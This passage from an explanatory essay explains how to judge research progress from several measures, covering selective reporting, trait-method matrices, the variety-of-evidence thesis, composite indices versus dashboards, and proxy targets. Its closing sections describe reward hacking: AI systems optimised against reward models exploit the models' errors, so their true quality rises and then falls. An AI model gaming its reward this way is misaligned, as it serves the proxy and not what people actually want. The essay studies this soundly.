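Agreement also means less if someone has selected for it. Suppose a university follows ten indicators that have nothing to do with the quality of its research, and each is equally likely to rise or fall in any year, independently of the others. If the university names four of them in advance, the chance that all four will rise is 6%. If it waits for the results before choosing, the chance that it will have four rising indicators to report is 83%. Readers of its report need to know how many indicators it looked at.

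Selection can also be less deliberate. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Stegenga and Menon recount that the biologist Fitz-James observed it with light and electron microscopes after preserving the cells in several ways, and in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes, and research into their function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts, and new ways of preserving bacteria helped change their minds.

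Some of the early results had conflicted. Fitz-James cited the matching ones as support and attributed the conflicting ones to differences in the experiments. Each explanation may have been reasonable, but the results that remained after this selection were bound to agree. A funder can guard against the same mistake by naming its indicators before it sees the results, and by scrutinizing indicators that support its view as closely as those that don't.

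### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, present a test for shared error. Every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. One example of a method's influence is the *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression of a person affects every rating. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality had a correlation of 0.63, though the traits themselves are unlikely to be so closely related.

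To separate the trait from the method, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose outside reviewers and the laboratories' own staff each rate 200 laboratories for originality and rigour, with these invented results:

| | Reviewers: originality | Reviewers: rigour | Staff: originality | Staff: rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: originality | (0.90) | | | |
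| Reviewers: rigour | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
| Staff: originality | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.85) | |
| Staff: rigour | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.70 | (0.86) |

The numbers in brackets are *reliabilities*, which show how well each rating agrees with a repeat of itself.

*Convergent validity* requires different methods of measuring the same trait to agree. Reviewers and staff agree about originality at 0.45 and about rigour at 0.42, so their ratings show some convergence. A funder with only these two numbers might conclude that the ratings work.

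*Discriminant validity* requires measures of different traits to differ. The reviewers' originality ratings should therefore agree more with the staff's originality ratings than with the staff's rigour ratings, and they do, but only slightly (0.45 against 0.38). They should also agree more with the staff's originality ratings than with the reviewers' own rigour ratings, but they agree much less (0.45 against 0.75). The reviewers and staff seem to share an opinion of which laboratories are good but to have little information about originality or rigour in particular. Scores on AI safety benchmarks would raise a similar doubt if they mostly tracked how capable each system was.

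Campbell and Fiske also check whether the traits correlate in the same pattern under every method, which requires at least three traits. They found that few published tests met all these conditions. In a 1934 study, for example, children rated their schoolmates for courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and the same schoolmates took a word-association test of the four traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

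Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that random error, as well as real disagreement, lowers raw correlations of this kind. The word-association test was very unreliable (0.28 to 0.42), which alone would lower its correlation with any other measure. The usual correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This raises the agreement between the two methods to between 0.18 and 0.28, but it also raises the correlations between the children's ratings of different traits to between 0.80 and 0.92, which means the children were still mostly recording one general opinion.

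Marsh and colleagues correct for random error by measuring each trait with several questions, and they add statistical tests for each of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. They also stress that the line between trait and method depends on the purpose of the measurement. A funder who wants to measure originality would treat a reviewer's tendency to favour well-known laboratories as an error, but a sociologist who studies reputation would want to measure that tendency.

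### Whether varied evidence always supports a conclusion more

Philosophers call the idea behind triangulation the *variety-of-evidence thesis*: if all else is equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann show that this can be false. They imagine an instrument that always gives the right answer if it is reliable, and otherwise gives a positive result with probability *a*, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

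Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, an unreliable one gives a positive result 10% of the time, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. Two positive results from separate instruments raise the probability to 92%. Two from the same instrument raise it to 96%. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the repeat is evidence that this one works. With separate instruments, each has only one result to vouch for it. If p is the chance that an instrument is reliable, separate instruments are better only when

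1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − p) > 0

This condition always holds when instruments are more likely to be reliable than not. With an 80% chance of reliability and *a* = 0.5, separate instruments give a probability of 99%, compared with 94% for a single instrument.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources rarely give random answers. They are usually biased, so they repeat the same wrong answer. In the example with a 20% chance of reliability, one positive result raises the probability to 78%. On Claveau's assumption, a second positive result from the same instrument leaves the probability at 78%, but one from a separate instrument raises it to 92%. His model suits research evaluation better, because a database with missing records or a reviewer who favours famous laboratories will produce the same error again.

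Claveau also considered partly independent sources and found that a little more independence can sometimes weaken the support. In his model, this happens only when the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent. With Landes's simpler measure, these exceptions disappear, although those in Bovens and Hartmann's model remain.

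*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, covers a harder case, in which what a source reports on can vary as well as the source itself. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has made a breakthrough. Two signs, such as a major prize and a new company, would each appear 33% of the time after a breakthrough and 1% of the time without one. The funder relies on one informant, who is 75% likely to be reliable and 8% likely to report good news whatever happens. If the informant reports the prize, the probability of a breakthrough rises to 79%. If the informant then reports the company too, it falls to 67%. Each sign is uncommon even after a breakthrough, so reports of both make it more likely that the informant reports good news regardless. If the informant had only repeated the news of the prize, the probability would have stayed at 79%.

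Landes's objection does not affect this example, because the reports come from a single source and the result does not depend on how anyone measures partial independence. A later paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), models reliable sources that make random errors and biased sources that are sometimes right, and the thesis still has exceptions. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. It is still a good one for choosing indicators of research progress, where persistent bias is common. Their example is mainly a reason not to seek variety by asking the same doubtful source about more things.

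*Evidence Triangulation in Health Research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) advises researchers to identify the most important weakness of the evidence they have, then look for new evidence that does not share it. A funder that already has three citation measures would probably learn more from a single attempt to repeat a laboratory's experiments than from a fourth citation measure.

### Reading disagreement

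Measures often disagree, and philosophers dispute what to do then. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, warns that arguments from agreement can lead to false conclusions. In a reply to him, *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2015), Hey reports that Stegenga considers them "worse than useless" when different kinds of evidence conflict, because there is no coherent way to combine them. Hey argues that agreement is still worth seeking as an aim of research. This seems right if the researchers look for the cause of the conflict. The possible causes predict different things, so an evaluator can often tell them apart:

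| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Repeat both measures and average the results | The gap shrinks |
| Too narrow a range of cases | Add much better and much worse cases | The measures begin to agree |
| Different questions | Apply both measures to the same period, people and kind of work | The gap closes |
| Bias in one measure | Apply it where the target cannot have changed | It shows a change anyway |
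| A measure of the wrong thing | Compare it with measures of other traits | It agrees with them better than with measures of its own trait |
| A target with separate parts | Measure each part in several ways | The measures agree within each part but not across parts |

Random error is the easiest cause of disagreement to check. If two measures have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, random error alone will produce a gap at least as large as the one between scores of 4 and 2.5 about 29% of the time. It would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 4 and −1, so those scores need another explanation.

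Even good measures agree less when the cases being compared are similar. Koltun and Hafner's comparison of the h-index with scientific awards included only highly cited researchers, who differ less from one another than scientists in general. This may be one reason the two rankings agreed only weakly even in 1989. It would explain the later decline in agreement only if the range of researchers had narrowed over time.

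Epidemiologists detect bias using *negative controls*, in which they repeat a study with a cause or outcome that should show no effect. A funder could do the same. Suppose a laboratory's recent papers receive 40% more citations a year than its papers did before it won a large grant. The funder could check whether yearly citations have also risen for papers the laboratory finished before the money arrived. If they have risen by 25%, better work cannot be the reason, because the grant came too late to improve those papers. The laboratory may have become better known, or the database may have grown, and the same cause may explain most of the 40%.

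Two sound measures can disagree because, as Campbell and Fiske note, the supposed trait may not be a single thing. For example, a laboratory may get better at predicting results but no better at explaining them, so its prediction scores rise while expert ratings of its theories stay level. An evaluator who averaged the two would report modest overall progress and miss the more useful finding that only prediction had improved.

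Measures that seem to conflict may also measure different things. Lawlor and colleagues examined three estimates, compiled by Ference and colleagues, of how much lower blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease. Genetic studies gave the largest reduction, studies that followed people over time gave a smaller one, and drug trials gave the smallest. Bias was a poor explanation for these differences, because the likely biases would have exaggerated the effect in the follow-up studies and drug trials, while the genetic studies seemed to have little bias. If bias were the cause, the genetic estimate should have been the smallest.

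People in the genetic studies had had lower blood pressure for about 55 years on average, because they carry their genes from birth, compared with 13 years in the follow-up studies and 5 in the trials. Once Lawlor and colleagues allowed for this, the three estimates were broadly consistent. The difference in duration is a plausible explanation, but three estimates would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six. If the explanation is right, the same treatment should reduce the risk more in a ten-year trial than in a five-year one, which researchers could test.

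## Combining several measures into one verdict

An evaluator who understands why measures disagree must still reach a verdict. Suppose a funder can renew only one of two research programmes. It has scored both from 0 to 100 on originality, on the importance of their questions, and on replication, meaning how well their results hold up when others repeat the work. Programme A scores 90, 90 and 10. Programme B scores 60 on all three. Even if all six scores are accurate, the funder has to decide whether the originality and importance of A's work make up for results that mostly fail to replicate.

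One option is a *composite index*, a single number computed from several indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which this organisation of mostly wealthy countries wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to build one. The funder can also set a separate minimum for each indicator, leave the scores side by side on a *dashboard*, or ask experts. The choice of method decides which programme wins:

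| Method | Programme A | Programme B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 | 60 | B |
| Worst score | 10 | 60 | B |
| At least 50 on every indicator | Fails | Passes | B |
| Dashboard | 90, 90, 10 | 60, 60, 60 | Left to the reader |
| Structured expert judgement | Experts' rating | Experts' rating | Depends on the experts |

### Whether strength makes up for weakness

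With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one indicator always makes up for a point lost on another. If none of A's results held up, its scores would be 90, 90 and 0, and it would still tie with B at a mean of 60.

To get the geometric mean, the funder multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so A scores (90 × 90 × 10)^(1/3) = 43.3. Equal percentage changes in any of the three scores now have the same effect, so one extra point for replication raises A's result about nine times as much as one extra point for originality. The European Commission's *Step 6. Aggregation* (2023), a set of training slides, describes a country with scores of 10, 8.6 and 1.4. If it gains a point on the 8.6 and loses one on the 1.4, its arithmetic mean stays at 6.7, but its geometric mean falls from 4.9 to 3.4. High scores can still make up for a low one, but less easily. A would overtake B if its replication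 score rose above 27.

The United Nations made this switch in its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the two formulas, where L, S and Y are the scores for the three components:

Before 2010: H = (L + S + Y) / 3

Since 2010: H = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

The aim was to stop a high score on one component from fully making up for a low score on another. But multiplying also makes an improvement in one component count for less when another is low, which the economist Martin Ravallion criticised in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011). He calculated that in Zimbabwe, an extra year of life expectancy raised the new index only as much as about 50 cents of extra yearly income per person, compared with almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income was so low that its people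 would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to bring its index up to that of the next-lowest country. Similarly, raising A's originality from 80 to 90 would add 3.5 points to its geometric mean if its other scores were both 90, but with a replication score of 10 it adds only 1.7.

If the verdict is the worst score, a high score on one indicator never makes up for a low score on another. This suits a target that fails completely if any part of it fails, but it ignores how far the other scores are above the lowest. A's two scores of 90 could fall to 11 without changing its result. The worst score is also sensitive to noise. Suppose B's true value is 60 on every indicator, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the lowest of three scores will be 51.5, and the lowest of ten will be 44.6. Adding indicators will therefore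 lower programmes' worst scores even if the research stays the same.

Separate thresholds are more flexible, because the funder can demand 50 for replication and only 20 for originality. But a programme gains nothing by exceeding a threshold, and a small error near one can decide whether it passes. With the errors just described, B would reach 50 on any one indicator 84% of the time, but on all three only 60% of the time. Thresholds also don't rank the programmes that pass, so a funder will usually need another rule to do that.

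In structured expert judgement, experts answer the same questions by a fixed procedure, such as rating each programme alone and giving written reasons before they discuss it. The World Bank assesses borrowing countries in a similar way. Its country teams rate 16 aspects of policy and institutions and justify each rating in writing, and others then review the ratings. Experts at the African Development Bank completed the same questionnaire for African countries. Ravallion reports that the two banks' governance ratings correlated at 0.67 for 2005 and 0.87 for 2009, but warns that the two sets are not independent.

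Experts can use information that no formula includes. They might know, for example, that the laboratories that failed to repeat A's results had used the wrong equipment. But nobody can see how the experts trade one quality against another. The OECD handbook describes a method for working this out, *conjoint analysis*, in which experts rank invented cases and an analyst infers the trade-offs from their rankings. A panel that ranked a programme with scores of 90, 90 and 30 below B would be stricter about replication than the geometric mean is.

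### Putting indicators on one scale

The funder's three indicators already run from 0 to 100. Real indicators come in different units, such as citations, pounds and percentages, so an evaluator has to rescale them before combining them. A common method is *min-max scaling*, which sets the lowest value in the group to 0 and the highest to 100.

Suppose that among all the programmes the funder supports, scores for originality and importance run from 0 to 100, but scores for replication run only from 10 to 60. Min-max scaling leaves the first two indicators unchanged and stretches the third, so A's 10 becomes 0 and B's 60 becomes 100. B now has the higher arithmetic mean, 73.3 to A's 60, because each original point for replication counts twice as much as before. A's geometric mean is now 0, and would be 0 however well A did on the other indicators.

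Evaluators can instead measure how many standard deviations each score lies from the average, which reduces the influence of the two most extreme programmes without removing it. Or they can replace the scores with ranks, which protects the result from outliers but discards the size of every gap. Ranks also make the result depend on which others are being compared. In an example from the OECD handbook, four countries are ranked on seven indicators and get 3, 2, 1 or 0 points on each. Their totals are 13, 12, 11 and 6. If the last country drops out and the rest get 2, 1 or 0 points on each indicator, the totals become 6, 7 and 8. The order of the three has reversed, although nothing about them has changed.

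Evaluators who want to measure progress should fix the scale at the start. If they rescale scores every year to that year's best and worst programmes, the whole field can improve without anyone's score rising.

### Weights and near-duplicates

If replication has a weight of w in the arithmetic mean and the other two indicators share the rest, A scores 90 − 80w and B scores 60, so A wins if w is below 0.375. Equal weights put w at 0.333, so A wins, but someone who thought replication mattered slightly more could rank B first.

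Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, point out that setting weights involves value judgements and want index makers to state their weights openly. Equal weights are a value judgement too, and the International Panel on Social Progress, in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), criticises index makers who adopt them merely for lack of a reason to prefer others. Ravallion notes that the weights on the Human Development Index's three components had not changed in 20 years, and doubts that its makers got them right the first time.

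In an average, a weight sets how many points on one indicator make up for a point lost on another, though people often think of it as a measure of importance. A funder should therefore ask its experts how much originality they would give up for one more point of replication, instead of asking which matters more. The OECD handbook describes two ways to collect such opinions. Experts can divide 100 points among the indicators, though their answers become inconsistent with more than about ten indicators. They can also compare the indicators in pairs, which takes 45 comparisons for ten indicators but exposes contradictions in their answers.

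Statistical methods can set weights without asking people to choose them. The Worldwide Governance Indicators, for example, give more weight to sources that agree closely with the others. This is reasonable only if the sources' errors are unrelated. Otherwise, the method can give the most weight to sources that share a bias.

Adding a near-duplicate measure gives more weight to the quality it measures, even if nobody intended that and the new measure adds no information. If the funder adds a second measure of originality on which A again scores 90 and B 60, A's lead on the arithmetic mean grows from 3.3 points to 10. If it instead adds a second measure of replication on which A again scores 10 and B 60, B wins 60 to 50.

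Index makers often drop one of two highly correlated indicators or reduce their weights. The OECD handbook warns against doing this because of correlation alone. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they could still reflect different aspects of how firms adopt technology. The funder has to judge whether two indicators measure the same thing. If they do, it can average them and give the average a single weight.

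### Testing the verdict

Many of these choices are open to argument, so an evaluator should find out which ones affect the result. In an *uncertainty analysis*, the evaluator recalculates the result under many reasonable combinations of choices to see how much it changes. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the evaluator identifies which choices cause the changes.

The OECD handbook applies both to the Technology Achievement Index, in which the United Nations combined eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. Among 23 countries, with equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth by the arithmetic mean and sixteenth by the geometric mean. It ranked ninth by a rule that counts the indicators on which each country beats each of the others. The analysts then varied the aggregation rule, the weights, the scaling and the choice of experts, and sometimes left out an indicator. Countries moved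 almost three places from their original rank on average, and those in the middle of the table moved most. On its own, the aggregation rule had the largest effect, followed by leaving out an indicator. Scaling made little difference, though it can decide a comparison as close as the one between A and B.

Index makers often test their weights by calculating the correlation between two versions of an index. It is better to test how the weights affect the decision that depends on the index, because Ravallion shows that even very highly correlated versions can lead to very different decisions. The World Bank allocates cheap loans using a version of its country ratings that gives extra weight to governance. Among 77 countries, this version has a correlation of 0.96 with the equally weighted one. But a 1% change in the index changes a country's allocation per person by about 5%. Ravallion estimates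 that the extra weight on governance raised the allocations of 16 countries by at least 20% and cut those of 15 others by at least 20%.

An evaluator of progress may have to decide whether to report an improvement at all. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* tested the improvements that countries had made on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013. More than two-thirds did not hold under the alternative weights in the test. If every component has risen, no set of positive weights can turn the improvement into a decline. If some components have fallen, the evaluator should report which weights the improvement depends on.

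### Choosing the results to report

Suppose a funder follows ten independent indicators and applies a 5% test to each, meaning a test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the research is standing still, the chance that at least one indicator passes is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

or 40%. A report that mentioned only that indicator would look like ordinary evidence of progress. The funder can also select among methods. If it already prefers A, it can use the arithmetic mean, and if it prefers B, it can use the geometric mean, and it can defend either choice with a respectable argument.

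The funder should therefore fix the scales, weights and aggregation rule, as well as the indicators, before it sees any results, and then report every indicator, including the nine that did not pass. It can also apply a stricter 0.5% test to each indicator. This lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but an improvement that the ordinary test would detect 80% of the time will go undetected about half the time.

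A plan made in advance can also become outdated. A funder that decided in 2024 to judge AI systems' programming by SWE-bench Verified would have been committed to a benchmark that OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting in 2026. But if the funder can replace indicators whenever it likes, it can again choose the ones that support the verdict it wants. A reasonable compromise is to record the reason for a replacement before seeing the new indicator's results, and to publish both indicators for a while.

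Evaluators should recalculate earlier years' scores whenever they change a method. When the Human Development Index switched to the geometric mean, the values for sub-Saharan Africa dropped sharply. Anyone comparing figures published before and after the switch could have mistaken the change of formula for a decline in living conditions.

### One index or a dashboard

The best argument for a single index is that any decision requires trade-offs between measures, and the funder has to write them down to build the index. Critics can then recalculate the result with different weights. Readers of a dashboard make the trade-offs privately and can give most attention to whichever indicator supports what they already believe.

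An index can also detect a broad improvement that any single indicator would probably miss. Suppose ten indicators have independent errors and the true value of each rises by one standard error. Each indicator has about a 17% chance of showing a statistically significant change at the 5% level. Their average has an 89% chance, because averaging reduces the error but not the improvement. This advantage is greatest when the indicators are all proxies for one thing. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines AI benchmarks on that assumption. The advantage shrinks if the errors are correlated, and it can disappear if only one indicator has improved, since averaging then dilutes the change.

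One reason to use a dashboard is that an average hides the individual measures. A funder who sees only a score of 63.3 cannot tell that A's results rarely hold up, or what A's staff should fix. Ravallion argues that policymakers usually have to break an index into its components before they can act on it. A single set of weights also cannot suit people with different purposes. A company that wants to build on existing results will care more about replication than a funder looking for new ideas.

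An expert group hosted by the OECD concluded that no single measure can show how well a country is doing, and recommended a dashboard covering living standards, inequality and sustainability. The group also acknowledged in its report that the dashboard has to be small enough to understand. In a dashboard of forty indicators, some will nearly always be rising, so selective reporting becomes a problem again.

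*Composite indices of development* (2013) argues that a summary is needed as well as the separate indicators. The IPSP would start from a theory of the target, derive an index from it, and then break the index down into a dashboard. This is the best approach when such a theory exists. Economists who measure national income, for instance, can use market prices as weights. Originality and replication have no such prices, so an index of research progress will depend more on its makers' judgement.

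For research, a short dashboard therefore seems the better default, with minimum scores on measures where a weakness can't be offset by strengths elsewhere, and averages only for indicators that measure much the same thing. A funder that wants results others can build on should set a minimum for replication, which rules out A. A funder that wants bold ideas for others to test could reasonably choose A, if it settled on that aim before seeing the scores.

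## What happens when measures become targets

A funder that ties money to indicators needs to know what will happen to everything those indicators leave out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) answers this mathematically. Its model was meant for AI systems but fits a laboratory just as well, and Neth's example of the university department is based on it.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, and the target rises whenever any feature rises. Resources are limited, and raising any feature uses more of them. Each feature has a minimum value. An agent (a person, a laboratory or a machine) maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the features.

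Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent settles in a state where the proxy is as high as it can go, every feature outside the proxy is at its minimum. The proof can be illustrated with a laboratory that tries to maximise its paper count but still spends an hour a week rechecking old results. Rechecking adds nothing to the count, and the laboratory could spend that hour on another paper, so the count is not yet at its maximum. The laboratory could likewise raise the count by cutting back any other unmeasured feature that is still above its minimum.

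This can happen even if the laboratory doesn't dislike rechecking, but only if it cares about nothing except the count and the features compete for resources. If journals rejected papers from careless laboratories, dropping the checks would lower the count, so the laboratory would keep some of the checks. The theorem doesn't give a timescale. A laboratory might take decades to approach the final state, though an AI system that optimises a research metric could get there much sooner.

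### How the target rises and then falls

Neth illustrates the theorem with two features, x and y. Let x be the volume of a laboratory's work and y its care. The target is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can fall below 0, and the laboratory's resources limit it to states in which

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice the resources of the one before. In the best possible state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

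If the laboratory starts with both features at 3, it can raise x for a while by using spare resources. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y:

| Stage | x | y | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some care sacrificed | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Most care sacrificed | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

In the last step, the laboratory gives up a whole unit of care for 0.08 units of volume.

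A laboratory that starts with both features at 2 has a total of 4. It may climb to 6 on the way, but it also finishes at 4.25, slightly higher than it started. The reward therefore helps a mediocre laboratory even though it harms a good one. A funder that tested a publication bonus on its weakest laboratories could see them improve, extend the bonus to its strongest laboratories, and make those worse.

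### When maximising a proxy does harm

The theorem alone does not show that maximising a proxy is bad, because driving a feature to its minimum is harmless if the feature hardly matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*, which roughly means that, for any chosen level of the target, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than that level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, maximising it would eventually push the target below any chosen level, provided that an unmeasured feature can fall far enough.

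Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso. His example satisfies compactness, yet the laboratory that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 ends up better off, because y can't fall below 0. He also points out that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose the funder rescales the target as 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its place in the ranking, and a laboratory that maximises x makes the same mistakes, but compactness no longer holds.

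He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state where the target is as high as possible, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best state. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than they are today. Both laboratories in the example meet Minimal Balance, but only the one that starts at 3 and 3 meets Actual Balance.

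Actual Balance is close to being the conclusion it is supposed to prove, since the harm follows from it in one step. It is useful because the funder can use it to ask whether they would accept this laboratory if its unmeasured qualities fell as low as they can go, however much its scores improved. If one of those qualities is whether its results are true, the answer is surely no.

Maximising x ends 2.40 below the best possible total, so in Neth's framework, measuring more to find and maximise the true target is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.40. If it costs more, the funder must choose between maximising the proxy and doing nothing. For the laboratory at 3 and 3, doing nothing is better by 1.75.

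### Adding more measures

The theorem applies to any number of measures as long as they leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The target is the sum of the four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. They simulated a system that optimised only two of the features, and for every possible pair the target eventually fell below its starting value.

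To see what further measures would do, suppose that no feature can fall below 0 and that the site starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being, a total of 18. If the proxy is the sum of the measured features, the site ends up here:

| Features in the proxy | Final value of each | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue, engagement | 7.1 | 14.1 |
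| Revenue, engagement, diversity | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | 20 |

Adding a measure protects the feature it covers and raises the final target each time. But even when three of the four features are measured, the site ends up below 18, because well-being falls from 6 to 0. A dashboard of the three measured features would show revenue and engagement almost doubling and diversity falling slightly, from 6 to 5.8. Most readers would call that progress, with more confidence than if they had seen only revenue.

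If the site were worthless without a healthy community, the target would behave more like a geometric mean than a sum. It would be 0 in every row except the last, so the second and third measures would have made no difference.

Adding a measure can make things worse if it rewards a means to the target as though it were part of the target. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final one. The final goal brings a large reward, but afterwards the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives the intermediate goal a small reward, the agent does best by staying there, collecting on average a twentieth of the final reward. Similarly, if a research funder rewards discoveries and adds a little for winning grants, because grants lead to discoveries, its laboratories may spend their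 time on grant applications.

### Experiments with reward models

Developers run into this problem when they train AI chatbots on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They then optimise the chatbot for a high score, which is a proxy for what people actually prefer.

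People's judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for them. They trained smaller reward models on this "gold" model's choices and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score then showed what was happening to the target. They measured how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and called its square root d. One of their methods was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. For this method, the gain in gold score followed

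R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly it bends downwards. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

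The top-scoring answers got worse by the gold standard, so the reward models must have been making errors that optimisation favoured. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because it inflates the top answers' scores without making them worse answers. More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the problem.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods, with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for answer length removed one known way to score well, but others evidently remained, because the correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have increased it.

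An obvious remedy is to use several reward models, called an *ensemble*. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose one model scores an answer 9 and the other four score it 5, while all five score a second answer 5.5. The first answer ranks higher by the mean, 5.8 to 5.5, but the second ranks higher by the lowest score, 5.5 to 5. The second also ranks higher by the penalised mean if the penalty is half the variance, which lowers the first answer's score to 4.5.

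With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people, the improvement was about 75%. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation on the mislabelled data, but the two cautious rules did not. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues also penalised the language model slightly for moving away from its original behaviour. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times as large, and performance suffered noticeably.

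None of these rules helps if all five models give a bad answer a score of 9. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and did best when their members had been through separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Even then, the language model learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. This does not contradict the results of Coste and colleagues, because an average score can keep rising while particular faults persist. Correlated error also limits the value of averaging several citation measures from one database. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, has reduced the computing that ensembles need by letting the members share most of their network, but this seems more likely to add to shared errors than to remove them.

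More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true improvement M comparisons can support if the KL divergence may not exceed K. In their theoretical model, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Optimising harder therefore stops helping once the divergence K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. To make use of twice the divergence, a developer must square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

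Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model, where 1 is a perfect fit). A plain logarithm fitted that model's results almost as well (R² = 0.990), so the experiment supports steeply diminishing returns more firmly than the exact formula. The researchers also used an AI model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without retraining the language model. Even with these limitations, the result suggests that collecting more of the same data is unlikely to fix a proxy. The theoretical limit applies even when the comparisons reflect everything that matters, so a missing feature would be an additional problem.

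### Weaker rewards

Unlike the agent in the theorem, people usually care about more than their bonus. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used this fact to argue that an employer should sometimes reward good results less, or not at all.

A researcher on a fixed salary may be happy to work 40 hours a week and not mind how she divides them. If her funder asks her to, she will spend 20 hours writing papers and 20 checking results. A bonus for papers, however small, gives her a reason to spend all 40 hours writing. If it also persuades her to work 45 hours, the funder gains 25 hours of writing and loses all the checking. When unchecked papers are worth little, the fixed salary is better, even though it gives her no reason to work harder. If she cares about checking for its own sake, a small bonus will move only some of her hours from checking to writing, and it may be better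 than no bonus or a large one.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time. A decent measure of checking would therefore protect the checking and let the funder safely pay a larger bonus for papers. If no such measure exists, the funder can split the job and pay someone else a fixed salary to check results.

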